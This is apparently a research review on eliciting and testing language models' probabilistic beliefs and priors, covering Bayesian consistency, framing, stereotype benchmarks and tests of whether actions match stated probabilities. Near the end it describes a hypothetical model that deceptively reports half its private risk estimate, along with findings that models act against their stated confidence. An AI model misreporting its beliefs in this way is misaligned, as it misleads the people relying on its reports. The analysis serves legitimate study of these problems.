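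The researchers asked three models about future events, using 30 sets of related questions. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the answers allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and axiom. Within a single conversation, the share fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

Iterated learning is awkward to use with language models because each step starts from a fresh prompt, which removes the context that keeps a model's answers consistent. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent may sincerely hold beliefs that break the axioms of probability. However, no single probability distribution describes such beliefs.

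Consistency also depends on how researchers read the probabilities. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B about statements and their negations. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.29 on average when the researchers read them from the first token of the answer, and by 0.12 when the model wrote them out.

A good score can be misleading too. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude stated posteriors close to those calculated from their own stated priors and likelihoods. But in one of its experiments, 99 per cent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96 per cent of Claude's were infinite, because the model gave the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' rule then gives the same posterior whatever the prior, so agreement is easy and the answer contains no information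 about the prior.

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models' updates depart from Bayes' rule when the evidence is presented in different ways. Some presentations produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to trigger a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' probabilities about the world are wrong. For example, a model that overstates how reliable a medical test is will give better diagnoses if it also underreacts to the result. A researcher who used the stated reliability to work backwards from those diagnoses would infer the wrong prior.

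### The prior a model states and the prior it uses

In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) recovered two priors from GPT-3.5-turbo for the same medical tasks. One task was to detect urinary infections in people with dementia using sensors in their homes. A linear model does this by weighting each measurement, such as the number of bathroom visits. The researchers first asked GPT-3.5-turbo for a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, wording the request in 100 ways.

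They then told GPT-3.5-turbo to make the predictions itself, as a linear model would. They gave it 25 random sets of measurements at a time and calculated which weights would have produced its predictions. Repeating this many times gave a second distribution over the weights, the prior that GPT-3.5-turbo seemed to use.

On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 is the maximum, the distance between the two priors ranged from 0.15 for thyroid disease to 0.39 for urinary infections. The weights the model used in its predictions were often close to zero, as if the measurements hardly mattered. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model has relevant knowledge but can't apply it when it predicts. A statistical model of urinary infections that started from the stated priors became accurate more than six months earlier in the study than one that started from an uninformative prior.

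The researchers also gave GPT-3.5-turbo 25 real cases and checked whether the weights it used changed as Bayes' rule requires. They roughly did when the model predicted the progression of diabetes, but not when it predicted heart disease. On two other tasks, its predictions were too far from linear to tell. So we can't assume that a model that updates correctly on one task will also do so on a similar one. However, GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model with poor arithmetic, and newer ones may imitate a linear model more reliably.

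### Does training reveal a prior or install one?

If a model updates badly, researchers can train it to update better. Qiu and colleagues did this with a method they call Bayesian teaching. In their task, a simulated user chooses among three flights in each of five rounds, and the model has to learn the user's tastes in departure time, duration, stops and price. A conventional program can do this with Bayes' rule. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma 2 9B to imitate the program's recommendations, including its mistakes, and another copy to name the flight the user wanted.

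Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, compared both trained copies with the original model. The copy that had learned from the Bayesian program agreed with it 84 per cent of the time, the other copy 69 per cent, and the original model close to the 33 per cent expected by chance. The researchers could also decode beliefs about the user's tastes from the internal activity of both trained copies, but not from the original's.

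The researchers then overwrote part of this activity with the pattern for a different taste. The recommendations of the copy taught by the program mostly changed as Bayes' rule implies, scoring 0.77 on a measure of accuracy, while those of the other copy scored 0.52, close to chance.

Tsvilodub and colleagues say that the training "installs" beliefs, and for this task they are probably right, because the original model showed hardly any sign of beliefs about the user's tastes that training could have brought out. The program's prior also shapes its recommendations, especially in the first round, before it has learned anything about the user. A researcher who recovered a prior from a model trained to copy the program would therefore largely be measuring the program's prior.

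Training could still help to reveal a prior if it taught the model how to update without changing its initial beliefs. A researcher could check this by asking the model about subjects unrelated to the training, before giving it any evidence, once before the training and once after. If those answers stayed the same and later updates improved, the recovered prior would belong to the original model. Kim and colleagues also developed a form of training that pushes a model's first answer towards the ones it would settle on later. The target then comes from the model itself, but the training changes the first answers that a researcher would use to infer the prior.

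### How much error a recovered prior can tolerate

Suppose an agent gives evidence a weight w, so that a likelihood ratio of L multiplies its odds by L^w. For a Bayesian, w is 1. A researcher who undoes a single answer divides by L, so

recovered prior odds = real prior odds × L^(w − 1)

The error therefore depends on the strength of the evidence as well as on w. If w is 0.46, the slope for the larger Llama model above, the recovered odds are about 1.5 times too low for evidence of 2 to 1, 4.5 times too low for evidence of 16 to 1, and 14 times too low for evidence of 128 to 1.

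Iterated learning is less affected by underreaction. The next table uses the marble game again, with a real prior of 0.8 for the red bag and marbles that are 90 per cent reliable. It compares the priors recovered from a single stated probability with the one recovered from a long chain of samplers.

| Weight given to the evidence | From one answer, after a red marble | From one answer, after a blue marble | From a long chain |
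|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.59 |

Underreaction hardly affects the chain because even a learner who ignored the marbles and sampled from her prior would say "red" 80 per cent of the time. Overreaction distorts the chain more because learners then mostly repeat the colour they see. If the marbles were only 60 per cent reliable, every figure in the table would lie between 0.73 and 0.86, so these errors affect both methods less when the evidence is weak.

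Some errors of this kind can go undetected. An agent who starts with a flat prior over a coin's bias and counts every flip twice will predict heads with probability (1 + 2h) / (2 + 2n) after h heads in n flips. This equals (½ + h) / (1 + n), the prediction of a true Bayesian whose Beta prior has a and b both equal to ½. The recovered prior will predict all the agent's answers about the next flip, but it will overstate how strongly the agent initially expected a biased coin.

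A constant w is also easy to handle, because a researcher can estimate it and correct for it. But the updates that Imran and colleagues measured were scattered widely around the line, and many went in the wrong direction. Averaging over many questions reduces the scatter, but only if the errors are not biased in one direction.

A researcher can detect many of these problems by recovering the prior twice, from evidence that points in opposite directions. An agent that gives the marbles half their proper weight seems to have a prior of 0.57 after a red marble and 0.92 after a blue one. If the weight is the same for both colours, the geometric mean of the two recovered odds is 4 to 1, which gives the real prior of 0.8. If the recovered prior still varies with the evidence after such a correction, the researcher should not report any of the values as the model's prior.

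## Separating a model's prior from the effect of the prompt

Suppose a model reads that two people, aged 78 and 22, organised a book club, and a researcher asks it which of them was forgetful. If the model names the older one, there are at least three possible reasons. The model may already associate old age with forgetfulness. The text may have contained a clue. Or the model may favour whichever person comes first, in which case it would have named the younger one if the researcher had swapped their order.

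Only a model's standing tendency counts as its prior, but undoing Bayes' rule removes just the effect of evidence and leaves in the incidental effects of wording, option order and format. In November 2026 Cheng and colleagues, whose cipher puzzle appeared earlier, proposed a way to separate these influences. They treat the task as an inverse problem, working back from noisy measurements to the quantity that produced them.

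### Prior plus evidence plus noise

The method has five steps:

1. The researcher gives a model m prompts with the same K possible answers and reads the probability of each answer.
2. She picks one answer as a reference and takes the logarithm of every other answer's probability divided by the reference's. These are the log-ratios.
3. She assumes that the log-ratios for prompt i are a sum of three terms, yᵢ = u + δᵢ + noise.
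4. She puts her own prior on u, a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1/τ.
5. She finds the most probable value of u and calculates how uncertain it is.

Here u is the model's prior, expressed as log-ratios, and it is the same for every prompt. δᵢ is the evidence in prompt i. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and covers everything else, including accidents of wording. A log-ratio of zero means two answers are equally probable, so in step 4 the researcher starts out expecting no strong preference.

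In the marble game, a red bag is nine times as likely as the other kind to produce a red marble. If a model sees a red marble and gives the red bag odds of 36 to 1, the researcher subtracts the logarithm of 9 from the logarithm of 36 to get the logarithm of 4. The recovered prior odds are therefore 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. For a single prompt, the method is just Bayes' rule in reverse. It becomes useful when there are many prompts and the model's answers to them disagree.

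Cheng and colleagues find the best u by numerical optimisation, but under their assumptions ordinary calculus gives it directly:

u = Σᵢ (yᵢ − δᵢ) / (m + τσ²)

The standard deviation of the estimate is 1 / √(m/σ² + τ).

The researchers tested the algorithm on artificial data generated from a made-up prior over 26 answers, with evidence that favoured two of them. The algorithm recovered the prior closely, while a simple average of the outputs put too much probability on the two favoured answers. But the algorithm was given the true evidence terms to subtract, and nobody knows these terms for real language models. In both of their experiments on language models, the researchers used prompts that they assumed contained no relevant evidence.

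They list this as a limitation and suggest that future versions might learn the evidence terms from the prompts. That would solve only part of the problem. If we raise every δᵢ and lower u by the same amount, the predicted answers do not change. The data can therefore show how much more evidence one prompt contains than another, but any evidence that all the prompts share will end up in the recovered prior unless the researcher learns about it some other way.

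### What the estimate amounts to

When the evidence terms are zero, the formula is almost an average. Cheng and colleagues set τ to 1 and used 200 prompts for the ciphers. If σ is 2.2, the denominator is 204.8 instead of 200, so the researcher's own prior pulls the result towards zero by only about 2 per cent. What remains is the average log-ratio. In terms of probabilities, this is a geometric mean, rescaled so that the answers add up to 1:

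θₖ ∝ (p₁ₖ × p₂ₖ × … × pₘₖ)^(1/m)

where pᵢₖ is the probability of answer k after prompt i.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after one prompt and 0.5 after another. The odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, and their geometric mean is 3 to 1, so the recovered prior is 0.75. The plain average of the two probabilities is 0.7.

Which estimate is better depends on its purpose. If the model has one prior and the prompts shift its log-odds up and down at random, 0.75 is better. If the researcher wants to know how often the model will answer "yes" to prompts like these, 0.7 is better, because that is the share of "yes" answers she would get by sampling equally from both prompts. The two estimates can differ a lot when a few prompts produce extreme answers. If nine prompts give 0.5 and a tenth gives 0.9999, the plain average is 0.55 and the recovered prior is 0.72.

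The formula for the standard deviation also explains why the method tends to produce narrow intervals. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on half of 200 prompts and 0.1 on the other half. The average log-ratio is zero, so the recovered prior is 0.5, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.43 to 0.57. With 2,000 such prompts, the interval shrinks to between 0.48 and 0.52. Yet the model never gave a probability near 0.5, so it would be better described as having two tendencies, with something in the prompts selecting between them.

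A narrow interval shows that the researcher has measured an average precisely, but not that a single prior produced all the answers, because the method assumes that. The spread of the individual log-ratios is more informative on this point, and researchers could report it next to the interval.

### The ciphers again

Every prompt in the cipher experiment said that the text "was encrypted using a Caesar cipher" and asked for the shift; only the string of random letters varied. The narrow intervals therefore do not show that the preferences would hold if the wording changed.

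The probability distribution for Gemma 3 4B, the larger of the two Google models, had one dominant peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest this might reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which shifts letters by 3. The distribution for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B was more spread out, with more probability on high shifts.

If the researchers are right about the peak, the word "Caesar" in the prompt gave the model some evidence. All 200 prompts used the same words, so the effect of that wording became part of the recovered prior. This is harmless if we describe the result as a prior for puzzles about Caesar ciphers. To find out what the model expects of shift ciphers in general, the researchers would have to leave the name out. We also shouldn't expect an even distribution from a sensible solver, since nobody who wants to hide a message would choose a shift of 0.

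To test whether the preference is just a habit of producing certain numerals, a researcher could ask which letter replaces "a", so that the answer for a shift of 3 is "d". If the model then favours "d", the preference is for the shift itself, but if it favours a letter unrelated to the earlier preference, the first result probably came from the numeral habit.

### Stereotypes

The second experiment used *BBQ*, a well-known test of social bias. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote 325 templates about documented stereotypes and expanded them into 58,492 multiple-choice questions. The book club is one of their examples. The ambiguous version of a story introduces two people but doesn't give enough information to answer the question, so the correct answer is always "unknown" or an equivalent phrase.

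Cheng and colleagues used only the ambiguous stories. They labelled the three options as fitting the stereotype (S), going against it (A) or "unknown" (U). They then recovered a separate distribution for each of six subjects: age, disability, gender identity, race or ethnicity, religion, and sexual orientation.

The test's usual summary is a bias score. Among the answers that name a person, it takes twice the share that fit the stereotype, minus 1, and multiplies this by the share of all answers that are wrong. Naming anyone is wrong in an ambiguous story, so the wrong share is S + A, and the score is

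(S + A) × (2S / (S + A) − 1) = S − A

Very different distributions can have the same difference between S and A.

| S | A | U | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The first model in the table nearly always blames someone without grounds. The second usually declines to blame anyone, but follows the stereotype whenever it does answer. The third guesses every time, but its guesses don't lean toward or against the stereotype overall.

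For example, Cheng and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B had similar positive scores for disability and religion. For disability, it rarely favoured "unknown" and gave substantial probability to both people, whereas for religion it put most of the probability on "unknown" and the rest leaned towards the stereotype. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, often gave the two people about equal probability without putting a majority on "unknown", so it could score near zero even though it was often guessing.

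This is a good reason not to rely on the score alone, but we don't need a theory of priors to see it. Parrish and colleagues also report accuracy, which in ambiguous stories is U. Since the three shares add up to 1, we can calculate all of them from U and S − A.

The result is also hard to call a prior, because "the older person was forgetful" and "the younger person was forgetful" are hypotheses about the story, while "unknown" is a decision not to choose between them. A careful reader might think it 70 per cent likely that the older person was the forgetful one and still answer "unknown", because the answer is not in the text. The probability of U therefore depends largely on the response rule and on how bad a wrong accusation seems, and post-training may well have changed it. The ratio of S to A is closer to a prior over what happened.

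The assumption of one shared prior is also doubtful here. When Parrish and colleagues tested an earlier model, UnifiedQA, its bias against Black people was much stronger in questions about crime than in those about anger and violence, so an average over such questions does not describe any particular stereotype.

The intervals are probably also too narrow. Each template produces about 90 ambiguous questions on average, mostly by swapping the labels for the two people. If all the questions from a template behaved alike, there would be only as many independent observations as templates, and the correct intervals would be about nine times as wide.

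### Preferences for a letter

In the stereotype experiment the model answered with A, B or C, so a tendency to choose one letter could be mistaken for a belief about people. *BBQ* guards against a related problem by pairing each question, such as "Who was forgetful?", with its negation, such as "Who was not forgetful?" A model that always names the older person fits the stereotype on the first question and contradicts it on the second, so the two answers cancel out.

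The same can work for letters. Suppose a model adds a fixed bonus to the log-probability of A, whatever A stands for. If the stereotyped, counter-stereotyped and "unknown" answers each appear under A equally often, the bonus raises their average log-probabilities by the same amount and drops out of the ratios. It would not cancel exactly in a plain average of probabilities, so log-ratios have an advantage here, though it depends on balanced options and on the bonus being the same for every question.

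Other researchers estimate the preference for letters so that they can remove it, and they call it a "prior" too. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, examined this kind of correction in 41 versions of open models on 12 tests. They rotated the options so that each one appeared once under every letter, and then split a common measure of letter bias into two factors:

letter bias = share of questions whose answer changes × how unevenly those answers fall on the letters

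Two models can have the same letter bias even if one changes its answer on 40 per cent of questions when the options are reordered, with a slight lean towards one letter, and the other changes on 10 per cent, with a strong lean. Dividing out the letter prior reduced the lean but hardly changed the number of unstable answers. Asking each question in two opposite orders and multiplying the probabilities removed about a third of the unstable answers, although some of them settled on the same wrong option.

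Ok and colleagues also found that the unstable answers were mostly those where the two leading options had nearly equal probabilities. This complicates recovering a prior, because the best prompts for doing so contain little evidence, and with little evidence a small, incidental difference can determine the answer.

Reading the first token can also mislead because the option with the highest first-token probability often differs from the answer the model goes on to write, especially in models that are worse at following instructions (work reviewed in *From Retrieval to Weights*, 2026). The method can't be used at all on many commercial models, because their providers rarely reveal the probabilities of the options (*GYROval*, 2026). This is one reason Cheng and colleagues could not simply repeat their experiments on the leading commercial systems, and why their results from three models with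 1 to 4 billion parameters may not carry over to those systems.

### The same question in other words

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the incidental wording of a question affects a model's answers. In a controlled experiment with four models and three sets of questions, it compared repeated answers to one wording with answers to seven wordings that had the same meaning. Changing the wording made more difference than sampling again in 11 of 12 comparisons. On one set of questions, two answers from Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6 per cent of the time when the wording was the same, and 17.2 per cent of the time when it was different.

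Taking more samples from one prompt doesn't average out the effect of its wording. Suppose a researcher writes ten wordings and uses each for 200 questions. The log-odds of "yes" have a standard deviation of 1 within each wording, and the average log-odds for each wording have a standard deviation of 0.8 across wordings. If the overall average corresponds to a probability of 0.5 and she treats all 2,000 answers as independent, her interval runs from 0.49 to 0.51. If she accounts for having only ten wordings, it runs from about 0.38 to 0.62, and only more wordings will narrow it.

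The answer format also affects the response. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), GPT-4o mini almost always said "no" when asked whether one business model was better than another, but leaned towards "yes" when it answered the same question on a five-point scale or as a probability. Survey researchers have long known that people's answers also depend on the scale. The size of the effect varies a good deal between models. *DelegationBench* (2026) put 48 questions about whether an AI agent should act or ask first into five equivalent formats. Across these formats, the share of "act" answers varied by 4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 53 for GPT-OSS-20B.

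The probability a model gives to the same answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took the answers that five open models had given to four sets of questions and measured the probability of the same words in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. For a yes-or-no question, such a change would multiply the odds by about 16, as four heads in a row did for Anna.

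Much of this change may have little to do with confidence. After a bare question, a model might begin with "The answer is" or "That would be", which lowers the probability of it giving the answer alone. Most of the shift came from changing the instruction, and the effect was much smaller for four of the five models in a multiple-choice version that required only a letter. The stereotype experiment also used letters, so it was probably less affected.

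The context also changed how the answers ranked. Kim and Kang found that a correct answer received a higher probability than a wrong one 57 per cent of the time without the context and 76 per cent of the time with it. Applying the same correction to every probability therefore could not convert the probabilities measured with the context into those measured without it.

The stated probabilities also depended on wording. When Kim and Kang supplied a correct answer and asked how likely it was to be right, the models gave it a probability 11 percentage points higher if it appeared in its standard form than if it appeared as another accepted name for the same thing. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the context changed whether stated or token probabilities looked better calibrated, meaning closer to the actual rate of correct answers. They conclude that there is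 no neutral context to use as a baseline.

### Asking for more than one estimate

If a single answer is unreliable, one option is to ask for several at once. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared asking for one probability with asking for five, each with a weight. In one example, the prompt describes Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and asks how likely it is that he both drives a lorry and belongs to a birdwatching club. A model gave 2 per cent as a single answer. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5 to 5 per cent, with a weighted average of 1.925 per cent.

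Other results agreed less closely. Jhang registered 45 tests in advance across five model set-ups, some about the new format and others about biases in ordinary answers. Only 11 tests confirmed an effect in a definite direction, and only one effect was clearly larger than the threshold set for an important effect. In that test, Jhang told gpt-oss-120b that something had happened and then asked how likely it was. Asking for five estimates increased the error by about 10 percentage points. The same change reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by about 4 points.

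In another example, the prompt mentioned a randomly generated number before asking for an estimate of an unrelated quantity. When asked for a single estimate, Qwen3 8B followed the random number almost completely, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 1 means the estimate moves in proportion to the number. When asked for five estimates, it scored 0.34. For gpt-oss-120b, the score instead rose from 0.04 to 0.20. These last figures are only descriptive, but they suggest that no format will suit every model.

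A later experiment measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them. Asking for weights raised the average error on problems that required Bayes' rule by 2.75 percentage points. Averaging the estimates from the same response with the weights, rather than without them, changed the error by only 0.05 points. So the request itself had changed the estimates. Ramsey's worry that measuring a belief can change it applies to any method that asks a model to spell out its whole distribution.

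### Choices that do not last

The inverse-problem method assumes that something stays the same from prompt to prompt. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether anything does within a single conversation. A model secretly chose one of ten numbers, or one of ten named things, and another model tried to guess it with yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy which item it had chosen, and then continued the original conversation without that question.

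The "secret" choice changed at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o named a different number after 43 per cent of turns and a different thing after 23 per cent, even at temperature 0. Its yes-or-no answers never contradicted one another. It may have named, whenever asked, some item that fitted the conversation so far, without ever having made a choice as a person would.

The result shows that the answer to "Which did you choose?" partly depends on everything said since the choice. It does not rule out a prior, because a model without a fixed secret choice can still have a stable distribution over the ten items. Training Qwen2.5 14B to stay close to its first distribution reduced the changes from 37 to 14 per cent of turns, but the model's answers still contradicted one another in every game.

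Repeated agreement between a model's answers can also make its belief look firmer than it is. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that Qwen3 30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8 per cent.

Thirty correct answers out of 30 are weak evidence of how strongly a model holds a belief. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.97 will produce 30 out of 30 about 40 per cent of the time. Evidence of 100 to 1 against that answer would lower its probability to about 0.24. If the model had started at 0.9999, the same evidence would leave it at 0.99. Contrary evidence can therefore distinguish two models that sampling can hardly tell apart. Xu and colleagues found that knowledge of related facts was a better guide to whether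 an answer would withstand pressure. Models' answers were more resistant when they also answered related questions consistently.

### Framing in people and models

People are sensitive to wording too. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a hypothetical disease that threatens 600 people, and a programme that is certain to save 200 of them and let the other 400 die. People tend to choose the programme when it is described as saving 200, but prefer to gamble on saving everyone when it is described as letting 400 die.

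*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested models on four problems of this kind, each in both versions. In some conditions, a model could first read a few cards with more details about the options. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option when the text described gains than when it described losses.

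| Model | No cards | Two cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |

The cards usually helped, but most of their details counted against the gamble, so they gave a reason to play safe in either version. In a comparison with 198 students, those who opened at most one card showed a difference of 19 points. This result is hard to interpret because every student saw the two gain problems first, and the loss problems were about other subjects.

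Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) made a better comparison in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, giving 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. The conversational models were considerably more sensitive to framing than the people were, and were also very sensitive to the order of the options. Framing and order had almost no effect on the reasoning models. Comparisons between paired open models with and without training in mathematical reasoning suggest that this training accounts for much of the difference. All the models in the table above answered without reasoning first, which may be why framing affected them so much.

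Choices in these problems are not direct evidence of priors, because the text usually gives the probabilities and the frame seems to change how people and models value the outcomes. But a researcher could easily mistake this framing effect for a change in the prior. In one of Chandramouli and Gernand's problems, the safe option preserves $200,000 of a $600,000 fund, and the gamble preserves all of it with a probability between 10 and 50 per cent. Someone who cares only about the expected amount will gamble if she thinks the chance is above one-third. If a model plays safe in the gain version and gambles in the loss version, a researcher who ignores framing will conclude that its prior for success rose from below one-third to above it.

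The measured effect of a prompt can also depend on whether we look at the model's choices or its probabilities. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model called Jev chose the certain option almost every time in both frames, so its choices showed hardly any framing effect. But the probability it returned for the risky option was about 34 percentage points higher in the loss frame.

A person who has just read about 200 survivors may notice that the next question describes the same programme, so experimenters often show the two versions to different people and learn only the average effect. With a model, they can put each version to the same weights hundreds of times, each time in a new conversation. Chandramouli and Gernand did this, and also varied the wording, the order of the cards and the position of the safe option. A researcher who recovers a prior could do the same and report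 how far each change moves it.

The drawback of using separate conversations is that the answers are less consistent, as with Filbry and colleagues' Dutch books. In Jhang's study, models rated how probable combined descriptions were, such as the birdwatching lorry driver, either in the same conversation as their parts or in separate ones. A combination can't be more probable than any of its parts. In four model set-ups, the models rated the combination 2 to 3 percentage points higher, relative to its less likely part, when the questions came in separate conversations.

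## Whether an inferred belief predicts a model's other decisions

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, measured the probabilities that seven language models assigned to future events, then had the models bet on the same events. No model bet in line with its own probabilities more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet against theirs more often than not.

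Either the probabilities or the bets misrepresent what these models expect, and researchers can't observe the true belief to find out which. They can only check whether a number inferred from one kind of answer predicts another kind. A belief about an event should affect every decision that depends on the event, whereas a habit tied to one prompt should help predict only the answers to that prompt.

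Psychologists use the same check. *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations* reconstructed individual people's priors over faces from simple choices, aiming, as its title implies, to find representations that hold across tasks. A later study, *Tracking the contribution of inductive bias to individualised internal models*, fitted a model of each person's expectations to the speed of their correct key presses, then used it to predict when they would press a wrong key, and which one. The earlier check on GPT-4's causal judgements was less demanding because its new questions were the same kind as the old ones.

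### Bets against stated confidence

In Pal and colleagues' betting task, the market price of an outcome is the cost of a ticket that pays $1 if it happens. Suppose tickets on heads cost 25 cents and the coin is fair. Someone with $100 who wants the highest average return should spend all of it on heads. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of her money should spend a third of it. As a warm-up, the researchers told models to pursue each of these goals with a fair coin. GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models made every bet perfectly, and only Gemma 2 9B chose the wrong side on any bet.

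The real questions came from the forecasting site Metaculus and had opened after the models' training data ended. On these questions, when told to maximise logarithmic utility, most models placed bets that were further from the best bet, given their own probabilities, than betting nothing would have been. But the sides they chose under the two instructions had a correlation of about 0.9, so they were not betting at random.

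The models may have learned from the market price, but that should only make their bets smaller, not reverse them. For example, a forecaster who starts at 0.7 and sees a price of 0.9 might reasonably move to 0.85. Her estimate is still below the price, so she should still bet against the event, but with less money.

The models may also have bet on the outcome they thought more likely, instead of the one that was underpriced. The forecaster at 0.7 would then bet on the event when she should bet against it. The warm-up could not reveal this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. If so, the probabilities may have been sound and the response rule wrong.

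Two other tasks required no betting. In one, a model could answer a trivia question or call a search tool that it had been told was reliable. A consistent model should search more often when it is less confident. The models generally did, but the relationship was only moderate, and it was absent for some combinations of model and confidence measure. In the other task, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most likely to defend answers they were confident in and give up ones they doubted, while the Gemini models did no better than small open models.

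Models with better-calibrated probabilities were only slightly more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.17 between calibration and consistency across the experiments. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar failure. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, a model should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent confident. Models told about heavy penalties mostly went on answering, and lost far more than they would have if they had answered only when their stated confidence was above the best cut-off.

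Pal and colleagues think there are two causes. The usual ways of measuring confidence may miss whatever the model acts on, and the model may have no fixed confidence at all. They propose judging measures of confidence partly by how well they predict actions.

### Two tests of a stated probability

A researcher can't say that a bet is wrong without knowing what the bettor is trying to achieve. Pal and colleagues put a goal in the prompt, but a model might not adopt it. Yamin and colleagues devised two tests that require no assumptions about what the model values.

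Suppose a model reads a description x of a patient. In one conversation it states a probability p that the patient has a disease, and in another it chooses an action a. The true state θ is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. The sufficiency test requires that

a ⊥ θ | p

which means that once we know p, the action carries no further information about θ.

For example, suppose a model states a 30 per cent probability of disease for each of 100 patients. It diagnoses the disease in 40 of them, of whom 18 (45 per cent) have it, and clears the other 60, of whom 12 (20 per cent) have it. The stated probability is right on average, since 30 of the 100 are ill. But the patients it diagnoses are ill more often than those it clears, so it must have used something in the descriptions that its stated probability did not reflect.

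The monotonicity test requires choices to shift consistently as p rises. With two actions, this just means that the model diagnoses the disease more often at higher values of p. With more actions, there must be some set of weights d for which

Σₐ qₐ(p) × dₐ ≤ Σₐ qₐ(p′) × dₐ whenever p < p′

Here qₐ(p) is the probability of action a when the model states p. The weight dₐ is how much better action a is if the patient is ill than if she is well. The inequality must be strict wherever the choices change. The researchers don't need to know the weights, because a computer searches for any set that satisfies these conditions.

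Suppose that at a stated probability of 0.2 a model diagnoses 10 per cent of patients, clears 70 per cent and defers on 20 per cent. At 0.6 the figures are 50, 10 and 40 per cent. With weights of 1 for diagnosing, 0 for clearing and ½ for deferring, the weighted sum of these proportions rises from 0.2 to 0.7, so the choices pass the test.

Both tests follow from a loose idea of rationality. The agent tends to choose actions that are better by its own standards, but with some randomness. In symbols, its choice probabilities q maximise

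Σₐ qₐ × (expected utility of a) − C(q)

where C is a convex function that can make it costly to choose one action every time. The utility can be anything that depends only on the action and the true state. The description can then affect the action only through the agent's belief, so two patients about whom it has the same belief face the same chance of a diagnosis, even if only one of them is ill. This holds whether the agent dreads missed diagnoses or unnecessary treatment. If the action still carries information about the disease, no utility function can reconcile it with the stated probability.

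The utility must not depend on the description itself. If it could assign value to diagnosing patients over 50 for its own sake, any pattern of diagnoses would be compatible with any belief.

Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, some nearly rational agent who sincerely held the stated probabilities would produce exactly the same data. But the model may not be that agent. Suppose it privately estimates each patient's risk and always reports half of it. Patients with the same reported risk also have the same private risk, so the reports pass the sufficiency test. The model is also more likely to diagnose when the reported risk is higher, so they pass the monotonicity test. The model then looks just like an honest one that is willing to diagnose at a lower risk, so belief and utility are confounded here too. The tests can therefore refute a stated belief but can't rule out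 deception.

### Four medical tasks

The researchers applied the tests to heart disease, diabetes, fever and colic in crying infants. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from real records, and the fever and colic cases came from statistical models built by a paediatrics expert. The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each task, they used 200 cases and repeated every question five times. A language model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

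All 16 pairings of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure how badly, the researchers trained one program to predict the true state from the stated probability alone, and another to predict it from the stated probability and the action. The table shows the percentage by which adding the action reduced the squared error. A negative figure means that adding the action made the predictions slightly worse.

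| Task | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4 | 9.9 | 22.4 | 14.6 |
| Crying infants | 6.3 | 6.9 | −3.5 | 11.1 |
| Fever | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 30.1 |

The average was about 15 per cent for Llama and 5 or 6 per cent for the others. The stronger models' failures were therefore usually small, except for heart disease.

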